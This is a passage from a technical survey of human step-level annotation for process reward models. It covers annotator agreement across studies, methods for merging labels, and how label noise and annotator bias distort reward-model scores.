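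In their data, the first-error convention would leave out most of the wrong steps. Of 23,497 steps in 3,872 solutions, 9,693 were wrong. A solution has at most one first error, so at least 9,693 − 3,872 = 5,821 of the wrong steps, or 60%, came after an earlier one. The proportion may be lower in mathematics, because in audio tasks first errors cluster around the second and third steps, when the model describes the audio, and much of the later reasoning depends on that description.

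Labelling every step also requires more judgement, because annotators have to decide whether a later step relies on an earlier mistake or merely comes after it. They can disagree about this even when they agree where the mistake is.

Some failures don't clearly belong to any one step. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) asked people to find critical failures in model-written instructions for everyday goals. A failure is critical if it prevents the goal or makes the instructions unusable. One set of instructions for selling a share in an apartment leaves out the 30 days that the co-owners have to respond. An annotator could blame the step that prepares the sale agreement, where the wait should already have begun, or the step that transfers ownership too early. Another set says to cut a board into five equal pieces and later refers to the largest and the smallest piece. Each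 step is reasonable alone, and the failure is the contradiction between them.

### How often annotators agree

The studies report agreement in different ways and after different kinds of selection.

| Study | What annotators decided | Agreement | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues | First error in simple symbolic tasks | Alpha 0.979–0.998 | Tasks chosen partly for unambiguous mistakes |
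| Uesato and colleagues, training data | First error, grade-school mathematics | 92%; kappa 0.915 | Four of 21 annotators removed |
| Uesato and colleagues, test data | Any error in a solution with the right answer | 87%; kappa 0.34 | Only solutions with the right answer |
| Zheng and colleagues | First error, grade-school to Olympiad mathematics | First three annotators unanimous on 66% | About 30% of solutions discarded |
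| Sun and colleagues | First error, science and logic | All three annotators unanimous on 81% | About 15% discarded; probably measured after discussion |
| Chang and colleagues | Any critical failure in instructions | Alpha 0.593 | Three annotators chosen by a test |
| Chang and colleagues | Position of the first critical failure | Alpha 0.307 | The same three annotators |
| Zhao and colleagues | Which steps are wrong, audio questions | Over 95% | Only solutions on which two AI models agreed |

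The percentages for Zheng and colleagues and for Sun and colleagues are averages over their subsets, weighted by the number of solutions in each.

### Experts with reference solutions

Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise, who had to complete a tutorial and pass an exam. The annotators still hesitated over competition problems they weren't sure how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three people labelled each solution. If they didn't all agree, a fourth joined, then a fifth if needed, until three had given the same label. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three of the five agreed.

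Even among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators often differed:

| Source of problems | Unanimous on erroneous solutions | Unanimous on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Together these make up 65.9% of the 3,400 solutions kept. The kept solutions were only about 70% of those annotated, and almost all the rest lacked agreement, so the first three labels matched on about 0.659 × 0.70 = 46% of all annotated solutions.

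The same data imply that two annotators picked at random would agree on between about 50% and 64% of solutions. When three labels split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, and when all three differ, none does. Agreement would be highest if the 54% of solutions without unanimous labels all split two to one, which gives 46 + 54/3 = 64%. At least 13% of solutions must have split that way, because a fourth annotator was enough to settle them. Agreement would be lowest if the first three labels all differed on the other 41%, which gives 46 + 13/3, or about 50%.

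Annotators disagree about a smaller share of steps than of solutions, because to give the same first-error label they must agree on every step up to the error. If they read five steps on average before stopping, and each step was an independent chance to disagree, agreement on 50% to 64% of solutions would correspond to agreement on 87% to 91% of steps. By the earlier argument about minimum error rates, each annotator would then be wrong on at least 4% to 6% of steps, assuming every step has one correct label.

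Much of the disagreement on erroneous solutions is about where the error is. Annotators had the reference answer, so they knew that any solution with a wrong final answer contained a mistake. Of the 207 erroneous GSM8K solutions, 200 had a wrong final answer. The first three annotators disagreed on 69 of the 207, including at least 62 with a wrong final answer. Experts therefore disagreed about where the mistake was in nearly a third of the solutions with wrong final answers, even though these were grade-school problems.

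A solution that Uesato and colleagues sampled at random shows how annotators can disagree about which step is wrong. Lorraine trades stickers for buttons and should end up with 89 buttons. The model finds that she trades 27 small stickers and has three left, but never works out how many buttons she gets for the 27. It then correctly calculates that another trade gets her 60 buttons, but calls them stickers. It adds 3 + 20 + 60 and reports 83 buttons, counting the three leftover stickers as buttons. One annotator might mark the step that mislabels the buttons, another the final sum, and a third the place where the missing conversion belonged.

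Sometimes the experts agreed and were probably wrong. In fewer than 1% of cases, annotators agreed that a solution contained no error although its final answer was wrong, and Zheng and colleagues had to discard it. Unless the reference answer or the answer check was at fault, three experts had missed the same mistake. Most of these cases were at Olympiad level. Checking the final answer can't detect shared oversights when that answer is right.

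### Right answers with wrong steps

Solutions with right answers more often contain errors when the problems are harder. ProcessBench annotators marked a faulty step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. ProcessBench doesn't report annotator agreement separately for right-answer solutions, but Uesato and colleagues do for grade-school problems.

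Candidate annotators first had to pass a test that used solutions on which three of the researchers agreed about the first major mistake. They had to get at least three out of four right, and 21 of the 91 candidates joined the project. The researchers later removed four annotators who agreed with their colleagues on less than 75% of the solutions that two people had labelled. Those four had produced 21% of the training data.

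The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step in 92% of the training solutions with two labels, with a kappa of 0.915. The two figures are close because a first-error label has many possible values, so chance agreement is low. The researchers acknowledge that both figures are biased upward, because they measured agreement on the same solutions they had used to remove annotators. They expect the bias to be small because most annotators were either clearly good or clearly poor.

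ProcessBench gives a similar result for the same kind of problem. By the pair calculation above, two of its annotators agreed on 85% to 87% of the GSM8K solutions that were kept. Both figures are higher than they would be for all annotators and all solutions, because Uesato and colleagues removed unreliable annotators and Zheng and colleagues removed disputed solutions.

To test their trained models, Uesato and colleagues had annotators judge whether solutions with the right final answer contained any wrong step. Raw agreement fell only slightly, to 87%, but kappa fell to 0.34. The researchers explain that a solution with a wrong answer usually has a clear mistake, while mistakes in a solution with the right answer can be subtle.

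Across the ten models tested, a rater found an error in 8.0% of solutions on average, but both raters found one in only 2.4%. So when one rater rejected a solution, the other also rejected it only about 30% of the time. For the model with the lowest error rate, 3.4%, the raters never rejected the same solution. When raters disagree this much, differences of a percentage point between training methods mean little.

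Some of these cases depend on how strict the reader is. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses in two days. The model writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and then correctly multiplies 6 by 2. The paper counts the reasoning as incorrect. The sentence is false, but a reader who follows the calculation could easily let it pass.

### Whether there is a failure, and where

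Chang and colleagues compared annotators' agreement on whether instructions fail with their agreement on where the instructions first fail. In pilot studies that produced 300 annotations, agreement was 0.273 (alpha). Many annotators flagged every difference from the reference instructions as critical, and others missed indisputable failures because the text read smoothly. The researchers then improved the training material, added examples of differences that did and did not matter, and chose the three people who did best on a qualification test.

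Three annotators labelled 200 sets of instructions, none of which required specialist knowledge. Inter-annotator agreement (alpha) was 0.593 on whether the instructions contained any critical failure and 0.307 on the position of the first one.

The paper doesn't specify which label the pilot figure of 0.273 refers to, so the rise to 0.593 can't be confidently attributed to better training. If the pilot figure measured agreement on whether a failure was present, agreement improved greatly, though partly because the researchers had selected better annotators. If it measured agreement on the failure's position, the comparable final figure is 0.307, so agreement improved very little.

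Even an alpha of 0.593 leaves many cases in dispute. The paper's other figures suggest that about half of the instructions contained a failure, so two annotators would disagree about half the time by chance. An alpha of 0.593 then means that a pair of annotators disagreed on about 0.407 × 0.5 = 20% of the instructions, on average. With three annotators and a yes-or-no label, any split leaves two of the three pairs in disagreement, so all three agreed on about 70% of the instructions and split on about 30%.

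Chang and colleagues had modelled their definition on process reward models, which look for the earliest wrong step. But annotators agreed less on where a failure occurred than on whether there was one. Partly for this reason, the researchers trained their judge to give one verdict on the whole set of instructions and used that verdict as the reward, instead of a denser one.

### PRM800K has no agreement figure

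Lightman and colleagues don't report how often two labellers agreed, although PRM800K is far larger than the other human datasets discussed here. Instead, they compared labellers with researchers. After the screening test, they mixed 10 to 20 more questions with known answers into each of ten rounds of labelling. They removed labellers whose labelling quality had fallen too far, and based training material on common mistakes.

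The labellers' scores on the test questions don't show how well they agreed with one another. For each question, researchers marked which steps could reasonably be labelled incorrect, so two labellers could both pass a question by marking different steps. Even if each question had only one acceptable answer, two labellers who each scored the required 75% might both be right on as few as half of the questions.

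The researchers collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions and trained on about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The quarter they left out were quality-control labels and labels from tasks that a labeller couldn't complete. The paper doesn't count the two separately, so we can't know how many solutions were too difficult to label.

The choice of solutions probably raised agreement in one way and lowered it in another. In the main phase, the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had wrong final answers but high scores from the current reward model, which was trained on earlier labels. Labellers had the right final answer, so they usually knew there was a mistake to find. But because the reward model had scored these solutions highly, their mistakes were probably harder to find than average.

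Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid steering labellers towards one method. Uesato and colleagues provided reference solutions, and when annotators corrected a faulty step, some corrections stayed too close to the reference even though the model had been following a different, valid approach. Reference solutions help annotators with hard problems, but they may also raise agreement by making annotators suspicious of the same unusual steps.

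### Agreement after discussion or selection

Sun and colleagues report high agreement, but they may have measured it after the annotators had seen one another's labels. Three annotators marked the first error in each solution and gave a reason. If they didn't all agree, each read the others' labels and reasons, and could accept them or argue against them. In a second round, they read one another's replies and decided whether to change their labels. The researchers discarded a solution if all three still disagreed.

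The paper does not state whether it measured agreement before or after these rounds, but it presents the high consensus as evidence that the rounds worked, which suggests that it measured agreement afterwards. In that case, the figures show how often annotators reached consensus through discussion rather than how reliable their independent labels were.

The paper reports that all three annotators agreed on 76.4% of solutions overall, but its figures for the nine subjects average 80.8% when weighted by size. If we use 80.8% and count the 15% of solutions that the researchers discarded as not unanimous, annotators were unanimous on about 69% of all solutions. That is well above the 46% in ProcessBench, but discussion may account for some or all of the difference. Annotators could also skip solutions they didn't feel qualified to judge.

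Zhao and colleagues measured agreement on easier cases. They had two AI models label every step and sorted the solutions by how closely the models agreed. Two people then reviewed 200 solutions on which the models had agreed completely. The reviewers agreed on over 95% of error positions and over 85% of error types. This supports using matching model labels to find clear cases, but gives little idea of how often people would agree where the models disagreed.

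### Which tasks produce agreement

Annotators agree most when they can check each step by following a fixed procedure. Tyen and colleagues used tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, and multi-step arithmetic. Their annotators had no special expertise, yet alpha was at least 0.979 on all four tasks that people labelled. In one solution, the model omits a word from the list it is sorting. The missing 30-day wait was also an omission, but here everyone can see which line should have contained the word.

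Differences between subjects in LSR-Ben partly fit this explanation, though they probably also reflect discussion.

| Subject | Average number of steps | All three annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive reasoning | 10.7 | 92.1% |
| Physics | 12.6 | 87.2% |
| Chemistry | 13.4 | 82.4% |
| Abductive reasoning | 13.3 | 81.1% |
| Computer science | 13.4 | 81.0% |
| Analogical reasoning | 16.6 | 79.1% |
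| Biology | 13.7 | 76.2% |
| Deductive reasoning | 21.1 | 76.2% |
| Mixed reasoning | 8.0 | 72.0% |

The inductive problems are synthetic and involve rules for transforming lists of numbers, so annotators can check a proposed rule by applying it. The mixed problems are crowdsourced and may require several kinds of reasoning. In biology, 43.5% of the errors were false claims about outside knowledge, compared with 19.6% in physics and 13.0% in chemistry. An annotator can catch such an error only by knowing the fact or looking it up. Ease of checking doesn't explain the deductive results so well. Those problems need only formal logic, yet agreement was among the lowest, perhaps because the solutions were so long.

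Length doesn't explain the pattern in general, since the mixed problems have the shortest solutions and the lowest agreement. Expertise doesn't ensure agreement either. People without special training agreed almost perfectly about sorted words, while doctoral-level mathematicians agreed on at most 64% of the ProcessBench solutions. Experts are usually given the harder problems, so expertise may still help, but not enough to make up for the difficulty.

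Agreement also depends on whether the final answer is right, which is a problem for dense rewards. When the answer is wrong, annotators know there is a mistake to find, but a program can detect a wrong answer without them. One of the main reasons to score individual steps is to catch faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. For solutions with right answers, Uesato and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.34, on grade-school problems and with annotators who had passed a test.

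## Merging several annotators' labels into one target

The most common way to merge several people's labels is a majority vote. Klie and colleagues found that 34% of the labelled datasets they surveyed used majority voting and 14% had someone settle the labels by hand. Only 1% used a statistical model of the annotators, and 46% did not clearly report a method. The right method depends on why the annotators disagreed.

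### Majority vote

Suppose that three annotators judge whether a step is right or wrong, each is correct 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is correct if all three are, or if exactly two are:

$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939$$

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 15% to about 6%.

Majority voting helps less when annotators share a misconception. Suppose every annotator accepts the same plausible but wrong argument on 10% of steps. To be correct on 85% of all steps, each must be right on 94.4% of the other steps. A majority vote of three annotators is then right on 99.1% of those steps and none of the misleading ones, or 89% of all steps. Adding more annotators cannot raise this above 90%.

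A majority vote also works badly when annotators overlook most errors. The table shows what different rules would mark if three annotators worked independently.

| A step counts as wrong if | Errors caught, if each annotator finds 70% | Errors caught, if each finds 30% | Correct steps marked, if each wrongly marks 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single annotator marks it | 70% | 30% | 2% |
| At least one of three marks it | 97% | 66% | 5.9% |
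| At least two of three mark it | 78% | 22% | 0.1% |
| All three mark it | 34% | 3% | Almost none |

The translators studied by Riley and colleagues found 70–75% of the errors they eventually marked, so a majority vote would help with labels like theirs. But when Uesato and colleagues had two raters check solutions with correct answers, one rater confirmed the other's rejections only about 30% of the time. If most of those rejections were justified, a majority of three would miss more errors than one rater. Counting a step as wrong whenever any of the three marks it would catch more errors, but if 5% of steps were wrong, 63% of the marked steps would be false alarms.

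If three annotators each mark the first error in a solution, they may choose different steps, such as 2, 4 and 7, so researchers need a rule for merging their labels. They can treat each annotator's mark as labeling that step and all later steps incorrect, then take a majority vote on each step. The first step voted incorrect is always the middle mark, here step 4. This is reasonable if the annotators found the same mistake but placed it differently. If they objected to different things, the merged label places the first error at a step that only one of them marked and that the annotator who chose step 7 had judged correct.

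### Adjudication and discussion

In adjudication, another person decides the disputed cases. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of work on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, had two people code each paper and a third decide where they differed. It reports 89.8% agreement (kappa 0.87) before the third person's decisions.

Adjudication, in which a third person labels only the steps where two annotators disagree, costs less than labelling every step three times. Two annotators who are each right 85% of the time disagree on 25.5% of steps, so each step needs about 2.26 labels on average. A third person of equal skill gives the same result as a three-way vote. An expert who settles 95% of the disputes correctly raises accuracy to 96.5%. Most of the remaining errors are on steps where the first two annotators made the same mistake, which the expert never sees. Sending the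 expert a random sample of agreed steps would show how common these shared mistakes are.

On questions of taste, the adjudicator's preference becomes the target in exactly the cases where people differ.

Annotators can also discuss their labels until they agree, as Sun and colleagues had theirs do. Discussion should correct simple oversights, but annotators may give way to a confident colleague. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested debate among language models labelling text. Average accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 66.7% for a single model, and they report that the models converged on consensus instead of the correct answer. People may behave differently, but this result is a reason to keep the labels from before the discussion. Those labels are also needed to measure reliability. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, for example, some free-text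 fields have a kappa of 1.00 only because the coders entered a consensus text.

### Weighting annotators by estimated accuracy

A vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their model gives every annotator a table of probabilities, π, for each combination of true label and given label. The probability that an item's true label is *k* is then

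$$P(k \mid \text{labels}) \propto q_k \prod_a \pi^{(a)}_{k,z_a}$$

where *q_k* is how common label *k* is and *z_a* is the label from annotator *a*. The calculation alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the annotators:

1. Take the majority vote as a first estimate of every true label.
2. Treat those estimates as correct, and count how often each annotator gives each label to items of each true type. Count how common each type is as well.
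3. Use the formula to recalculate the probabilities of the true labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting with these probabilities, until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose 10% of steps are wrong. Annotator A catches 90% of errors and wrongly marks 1% of correct steps, while B and C each catch 50% and wrongly mark 10%. If only A marks a step, the weight for "wrong" is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0225, and the weight for "right" is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0073. The step has a 76% probability of being wrong, although the majority approved it. If B and C mark a step and A doesn't, the probability is only 22%.

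The model assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same on every item and that annotators make mistakes independently. Annotators make more mistakes on hard steps, which violates the first assumption, and they may share misconceptions, which violates the second. If B and C share a misconception, the model can overestimate their accuracy because they agree, and give too little weight to A, who disagrees with them.

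The Dawid and Skene model also needs overlapping labels. As Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) explain in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, if every item has one label, the starting vote is that label, and the model estimates that every annotator is perfectly accurate. Even with many labels per item, the improvement over majority voting can be modest. They trained image classifiers on MS-COCO, a photo dataset in which about nine workers marked the objects in each image. F1 was 0.433 with majority votes, 0.447 with the Dawid and Skene model, and 0.512 with the dataset's final labels.

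### Keeping the spread of votes

Researchers can train on the annotators' vote shares instead of choosing a single label for each step. If two of three annotators approve a step, its target becomes 0.67 instead of 1, and a PRM minimises its loss by predicting 0.67. In experiments with simulated workers, Khetan and colleagues found that soft targets, either vote shares or the Dawid and Skene probabilities, clearly outperformed hard labels.

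The share of annotators who vote for a label can differ from the probability that the label is correct. If annotators are right 85% of the time and half of the steps are wrong, a two-to-one vote is correct 85% of the time, not 67%. If only 6% of steps are wrong, a two-to-one vote for "wrong" is correct just 27% of the time.

For a factual question, the target should be the estimated probability that the text is correct, because a false date is still false when two of three annotators carelessly approve it. For tone or style, the developers may want the vote share, because it estimates how many readers would object. In both cases, the reward has to preserve the graded score. Wu and colleagues convert each segment's prediction to +1 or −1, which would discard most of the information that the graded score adds.

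### Merging spans

Spans can be merged in several ways. Suppose a 40-word answer has three sentences, covering words 1–20, 21–30 and 31–40. Words 11–15 and 33–34 are wrong. Annotator A marks words 9–15 and 33–34, B marks 11–13 and (mistakenly) 24–26, and C marks 12–18.

| Rule | Marked text | Wrong words missed, out of 7 | Correct words marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union: anyone marked it | 9–18, 24–26, 33–34 | 0 | 8 |
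| Intersection: everyone marked it | 12–13 | 5 | 0 |
| Majority vote on each word | 11–15 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote on each sentence | First sentence | 2 | 15 |

The union keeps every error that anyone found, but also every false alarm and every overly wide boundary. The intersection removes those, along with most of the real errors. Voting on each word gets the first error exactly right because the annotators' boundaries were wrong in different directions. If all three had highlighted the whole clause, the merged label would have covered the whole clause too.

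A word-level vote can also create spans that nobody drew. If three people mark words 1–3, 3–6 and 5–8, the vote produces two spans, word 3 and words 5–6. This would double the penalty in a scheme that subtracts a fixed amount per error, since each person marked only one span.

Coarsening the labels to sentences removes disagreement about boundaries. A penalty on every token would also penalize the 15 correct words in the first sentence. A single penalty at the end of the sentence would be accurate, because it indicates only that the sentence contains an error.

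Coarsening the labels cannot recover the error in the third sentence, which only A noticed. It would therefore leave much of the disagreement in the translation data unresolved, because those annotators differed mainly over which passages to mark.

The merged label also depends on whether spans are converted to sentence labels before or after voting. If two of three annotators highlight different words in the same sentence, a word-level majority vote marks nothing, but a vote taken after converting each person's spans to sentence labels marks the sentence as faulty.

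### Relabelling old items or labelling new ones

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of *k* annotators' ratings is, given the reliability *r* of one annotator:

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If single ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the mean of three ratings a reliability of (3 × 0.5) / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) collected two new sets of 13 similarity ratings for each of 353 word pairs. Reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for the mean of 13, close to the 0.946 the formula gives.

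The formula applies to averages, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes. A soft target based on vote share is an average of ones and zeros, so the formula is a reasonable guide for it. Uesato and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.34 on solutions with right answers. From that starting point, three raters would reach about 0.61, and reaching 0.80 would take eight. Raters who share a misconception still count as agreeing. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting reliability for both single and combined ratings.

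With a fixed number of labels, collecting more labels per item means covering fewer items. If annotators are right 85% of the time, 12,000 labels could cover 12,000 steps once, with 1,800 mistakes, or 4,000 steps three times, with about 240 mistakes after voting. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared the same two ways of using 12,000 labels on four language tasks. Single labels produced the better model in all 11 combinations of task and model. On the task of selecting the span of a news article that answers a question, the larger model scored 50.3 with single labels and 47.9 with voted labels. Scores on that task varied by about 4.5 points between runs, so the consistent direction across tasks is stronger evidence than this gap.

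A third approach, which did slightly better on average, was to label 10,000 items once, train a model, and buy two more labels for each of the 1,000 items with the largest training loss, meaning those whose labels the model gave the lowest probability. In the sentiment task, 57% of the labels selected this way were wrong. Choosing items by loss worked better than choosing them at random. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) similarly estimates, for each item, whether another label would be more useful than labelling a new item.

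Khetan and colleagues show that, in theory, labelling everything once is the best strategy for their training method when annotators are at least 82.5% accurate. But they assume that the two labels are equally common. When errors are rare, even an annotator who approves everything can reach 82.5% accuracy.

Adding noisy data also stops helping at some point. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a study of reward models trained on comparisons of whole responses, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small initial set gave almost no improvement, while adding checked data kept improving the model. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares weak labels with good ones that cost ten times as much. Weak labels were the better purchase for budgets up to $64, and good ones for budgets above $1,024.

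For dense rewards, new model-written solutions cost very little, so most of the budget should probably go to labelling each new solution once. Second labels are most useful on the steps where a trained reward model's prediction differs most from the annotator's label. A random sample of items also needs several labels each, because we can't tell whether one annotator is stricter than another from one label per item.

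### What discarding removes

Many researchers drop items that annotators disagree on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a teaching text, recommends collecting three labels per comparison and discarding those with less than 70% agreement. Since two out of three is 67%, only unanimous items remain. The rule makes sense only if disputed items are worthless, or at least if the remaining items can represent them.

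Suppose that annotators are right 95% of the time on the easy three quarters of steps and 55% of the time on the hard quarter, which again averages 85%. Keeping only unanimous steps has these effects:

| | All steps | Unanimous steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share kept | 100% | 71% |
| Hard steps as a share of the set | 25% | 9% |
| Agreement between two of the original annotators | 80.5% | 100% |
| Agreement between a new annotator and the label | Not applicable | 91% |

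The remaining labels are 97% correct overall, but 35% of those on hard steps are still wrong. The reward model is therefore trained on few hard steps, and the labels for them are unreliable. Hard steps are as common in the new solutions it scores as they were before discarding. Reported agreement is also too high if researchers calculate it after discarding. The problem doesn't show up on a test set built the same way, because that set leaves out the same kinds of steps.

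Ke and colleagues had five people label 1,500 items for each of seven tasks. Keeping only the items on which at least four of the five agreed would discard 10% to 55% of the data, depending on the task. ProcessBench discarded about 30% under a different rule. Kappa does not predict the loss well. A task about medical privacy had the lowest kappa, 0.39, but would lose only 20% of its items.

Klie and colleagues advise finding out why annotators disagree before filtering, and prefer improving the guidelines, because filtering makes the data less diverse.

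### What clearer instructions can fix

Better instructions can make later labels more reliable without extra annotators. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test of reward models that judge answers about images. In pilot rounds, some annotators flagged doubtful points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture did not show which. The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, and gave examples of each. The share of answers on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75.

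If annotators were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would have gone from being right about 85% of the time to about 91%, and the majority from 94% to 98%. Some of the gain may come from telling annotators to ignore small faults. That suits a test of whole answers, but a dense reward trained on such labels would not penalise those faults.

Before collecting the five labels per item, Ke and colleagues had ten annotators label about 50 items from each task, answered their questions, and rewrote the unclear rules in the instructions. Even so, Fleiss' kappa in the final data ranged from 0.39 to 0.84. The researchers conclude that the remaining disagreement reflects real difficulty, partly because five completely different labels occurred on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, because three of the tasks had only two or three possible labels, which made five different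 answers impossible, and because an ambiguous rule would more often split annotators into two groups.

Their example is a payment to the "Leisure Tea House". Three annotators filed it under food and dining, which covers beverages, and two under culture and leisure, which covers leisure venues. A rule giving one category priority would probably have settled the disagreement. Researchers could give the disputed items to new annotators with the revised instructions to see which disagreements remain. If those annotators still split, a soft target would reflect their judgments more accurately than another rule would.

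A rule that produces agreement can also change what the label means. In the earlier example of the largest product, telling annotators to accept any true claim would settle their dispute over the unproved step 2, but it would also teach the reward model that missing proofs are acceptable.

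## How label errors change what the reward model learns

Some label errors remain even after researchers screen annotators and merge their votes. A reward model is trained to match all the labels, including the wrong ones. What it learns from the wrong ones depends on whether they are spread evenly over all steps or concentrated in certain kinds of step.

### Random errors squeeze the scores

Suppose that a step has probability *p* of being correct, given everything a PRM can see, and that annotators flip each label with probability *e*, whatever the step. The step then gets the label "correct" in two ways. Either it is correct and the label stays as it should be, or it is wrong and the label flips:

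$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

The usual training loss is lowest when the model's score for a step equals the share of such steps that carry the label "correct". With enough data, a PRM therefore learns *q* instead of *p*. If *e* is 0.1, a certainly correct step scores 0.9, a certainly wrong step scores 0.1, and a step with even odds of being correct stays at 0.5.

As long as *e* is below 0.5, a step with a higher *p* also has a higher *q*, so random flips don't change the order of the steps. They also leave each score on the same side of 0.5, so with unlimited data they would not affect a reward that depends only on that side, such as the +1 and −1 rewards that Wu and colleagues used.

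Real datasets are limited, and noise makes each label less informative. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, use the same formula to study PRMs for problems with images. They calculate that the expected squared size of the training update from one step is proportional to (1 − 4*e*)*p*(1 − *p*) + *e*. For a step with *p* = 0.95, flipping 10% of labels raises this from 0.0475 to 0.1285, of which 0.1 is noise that is the same for every step. The formula for *q* also implies that telling apart two kinds of step with *p* near 0.95 takes about four times as many labels with these flips as without them.

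### A penalty on length

When researchers multiply squeezed step scores to score a whole solution, a wrong solution can outrank a correct one. With *e* at 0.1, a correct step scores 0.9 and a wrong step scores 0.1. A solution with 23 correct steps then scores 0.9²³, or 0.089, while a two-step solution with a correct first step and a wrong second one scores 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.090. This happens even though the label flips were random and unrelated to length.

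| Labels flipped | Score of a correct step | Score of a wrong step | Shortest correct solution that loses to the wrong two-step one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 195 steps |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 60 steps |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 23 steps |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 13 steps |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 9 steps |

A 10% error rate is plausible for human annotators. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), annotators who compared clips of gameplay gave the wrong label 5% to 10% of the time. Few solutions in ProcessBench are as long as 23 steps, but a milder form of the problem affects much shorter solutions. At a 10% flip rate, a perfect ten-step solution scores 0.35, which is lower than the 0.37 for a three-step solution with two sound steps and a third that is more likely wrong than right (*p* = 0.45).

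Solutions of equal length keep their proper order, because each correct one has the same number of factors of 0.9. Using the lowest step score instead of the product removes the penalty on long solutions in theory, but a real PRM's scores vary from step to step, so a long solution has more chances to contain a score that is low by chance. If researchers know the label error rate *e*, they can correct each step score *q* by calculating (*q* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*) before multiplying.

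The damage seems small on ordinary problems. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) used a PRM to choose the best of eight solutions from each of four language models. Average accuracies were 40.7%, 57.6%, 24.7% and 42.1% when the PRM chose by the last step's score, and 40.6%, 57.8%, 23.7% and 42.1% when it chose by the product of the step scores.

If developers label every step after the first marked error as incorrect, the last step's score also comes to depend on the solution's length. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 2% of correct steps. In a solution without errors, the tenth step is then labelled incorrect 18% of the time and the twentieth 33% of the time, because a false alarm on that step or any earlier one is enough. The PRM therefore learns to give late steps lower scores. Datasets that leave steps after the first marked error unlabelled, as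 PRM800K mostly does, avoid this.

### Errors that are not random

Human errors rarely have the same rate for every step and both labels. Missed errors, for example, push in only one direction. If annotators pass a wrong step with probability *m* and mark a correct one with probability *f*, the model learns

$$q = m + (1-f-m)\,p$$

Suppose annotators miss 30% of errors (*m* = 0.3) and mark 2% of correct steps as wrong (*f* = 0.02). A step then scores above 0.5 whenever its probability of being correct, *p*, exceeds 0.29, so a reward with a cut-off at 0.5 approves many steps that are probably wrong. If annotators miss 70% of errors, even a step that is certainly wrong scores 0.70, and the reward never penalises anything. Moving the cut-off to 0.84 would fix this if annotators were equally likely to miss every kind of error.

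Annotators miss some kinds of error more often than others, which can make a reward model score a worse step above a better one. Suppose they catch 95% of arithmetic slips but only 30% of unjustified leaps. A model that learns to predict their labels would give a leap that is certainly wrong a score of 0.70, but an arithmetic step with a 60% chance of being correct only about 0.6. No cut-off could then accept the arithmetic step and reject the leap.

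Harder problems cause a similar distortion because annotators make more mistakes on them. If annotators flip 3% of labels on easy problems and 20% on hard ones, a perfect step in a hard problem's solution scores 0.80, while a step in an easy problem's solution with a 15% chance of being wrong scores 0.83. This matters when the scores serve as rewards across many problems, but not when comparing solutions to the same problem.

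Misplaced boundaries affect only nearby tokens. Shifting a five-token span one token to the right makes one wrong token count as correct and one correct token count as wrong. If the end of each span is equally likely to fall one token early, in the right place or one token late, two thirds of annotators mark the last wrong token and one third mark the correct token after it, so a cut-off at 0.5 recovers the true boundary. But if annotators habitually highlight the whole phrase around a wrong number, the model learns to penalise the phrase.

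If annotators stop labeling a solution at its first error and mark that error one step late, the real error gets a positive label and the step after it gets the solution's only negative label.

More data reduces the effect of random errors but doesn't correct misconceptions that annotators share. If nine out of ten annotators accept the same false argument, its score approaches 0.9 as the dataset grows, and the model only becomes more confident in it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a training method for comparisons of whole responses in which the chance that a label is reversed depends on the content and on how the two responses relate, which is more realistic than assuming a single rate. But the method attributes these flips mainly to outside causes, such as distraction, that corrupt an otherwise sound judgement, whereas a misconception is a fault in the judgement itself.

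### How accurate a reward model can look

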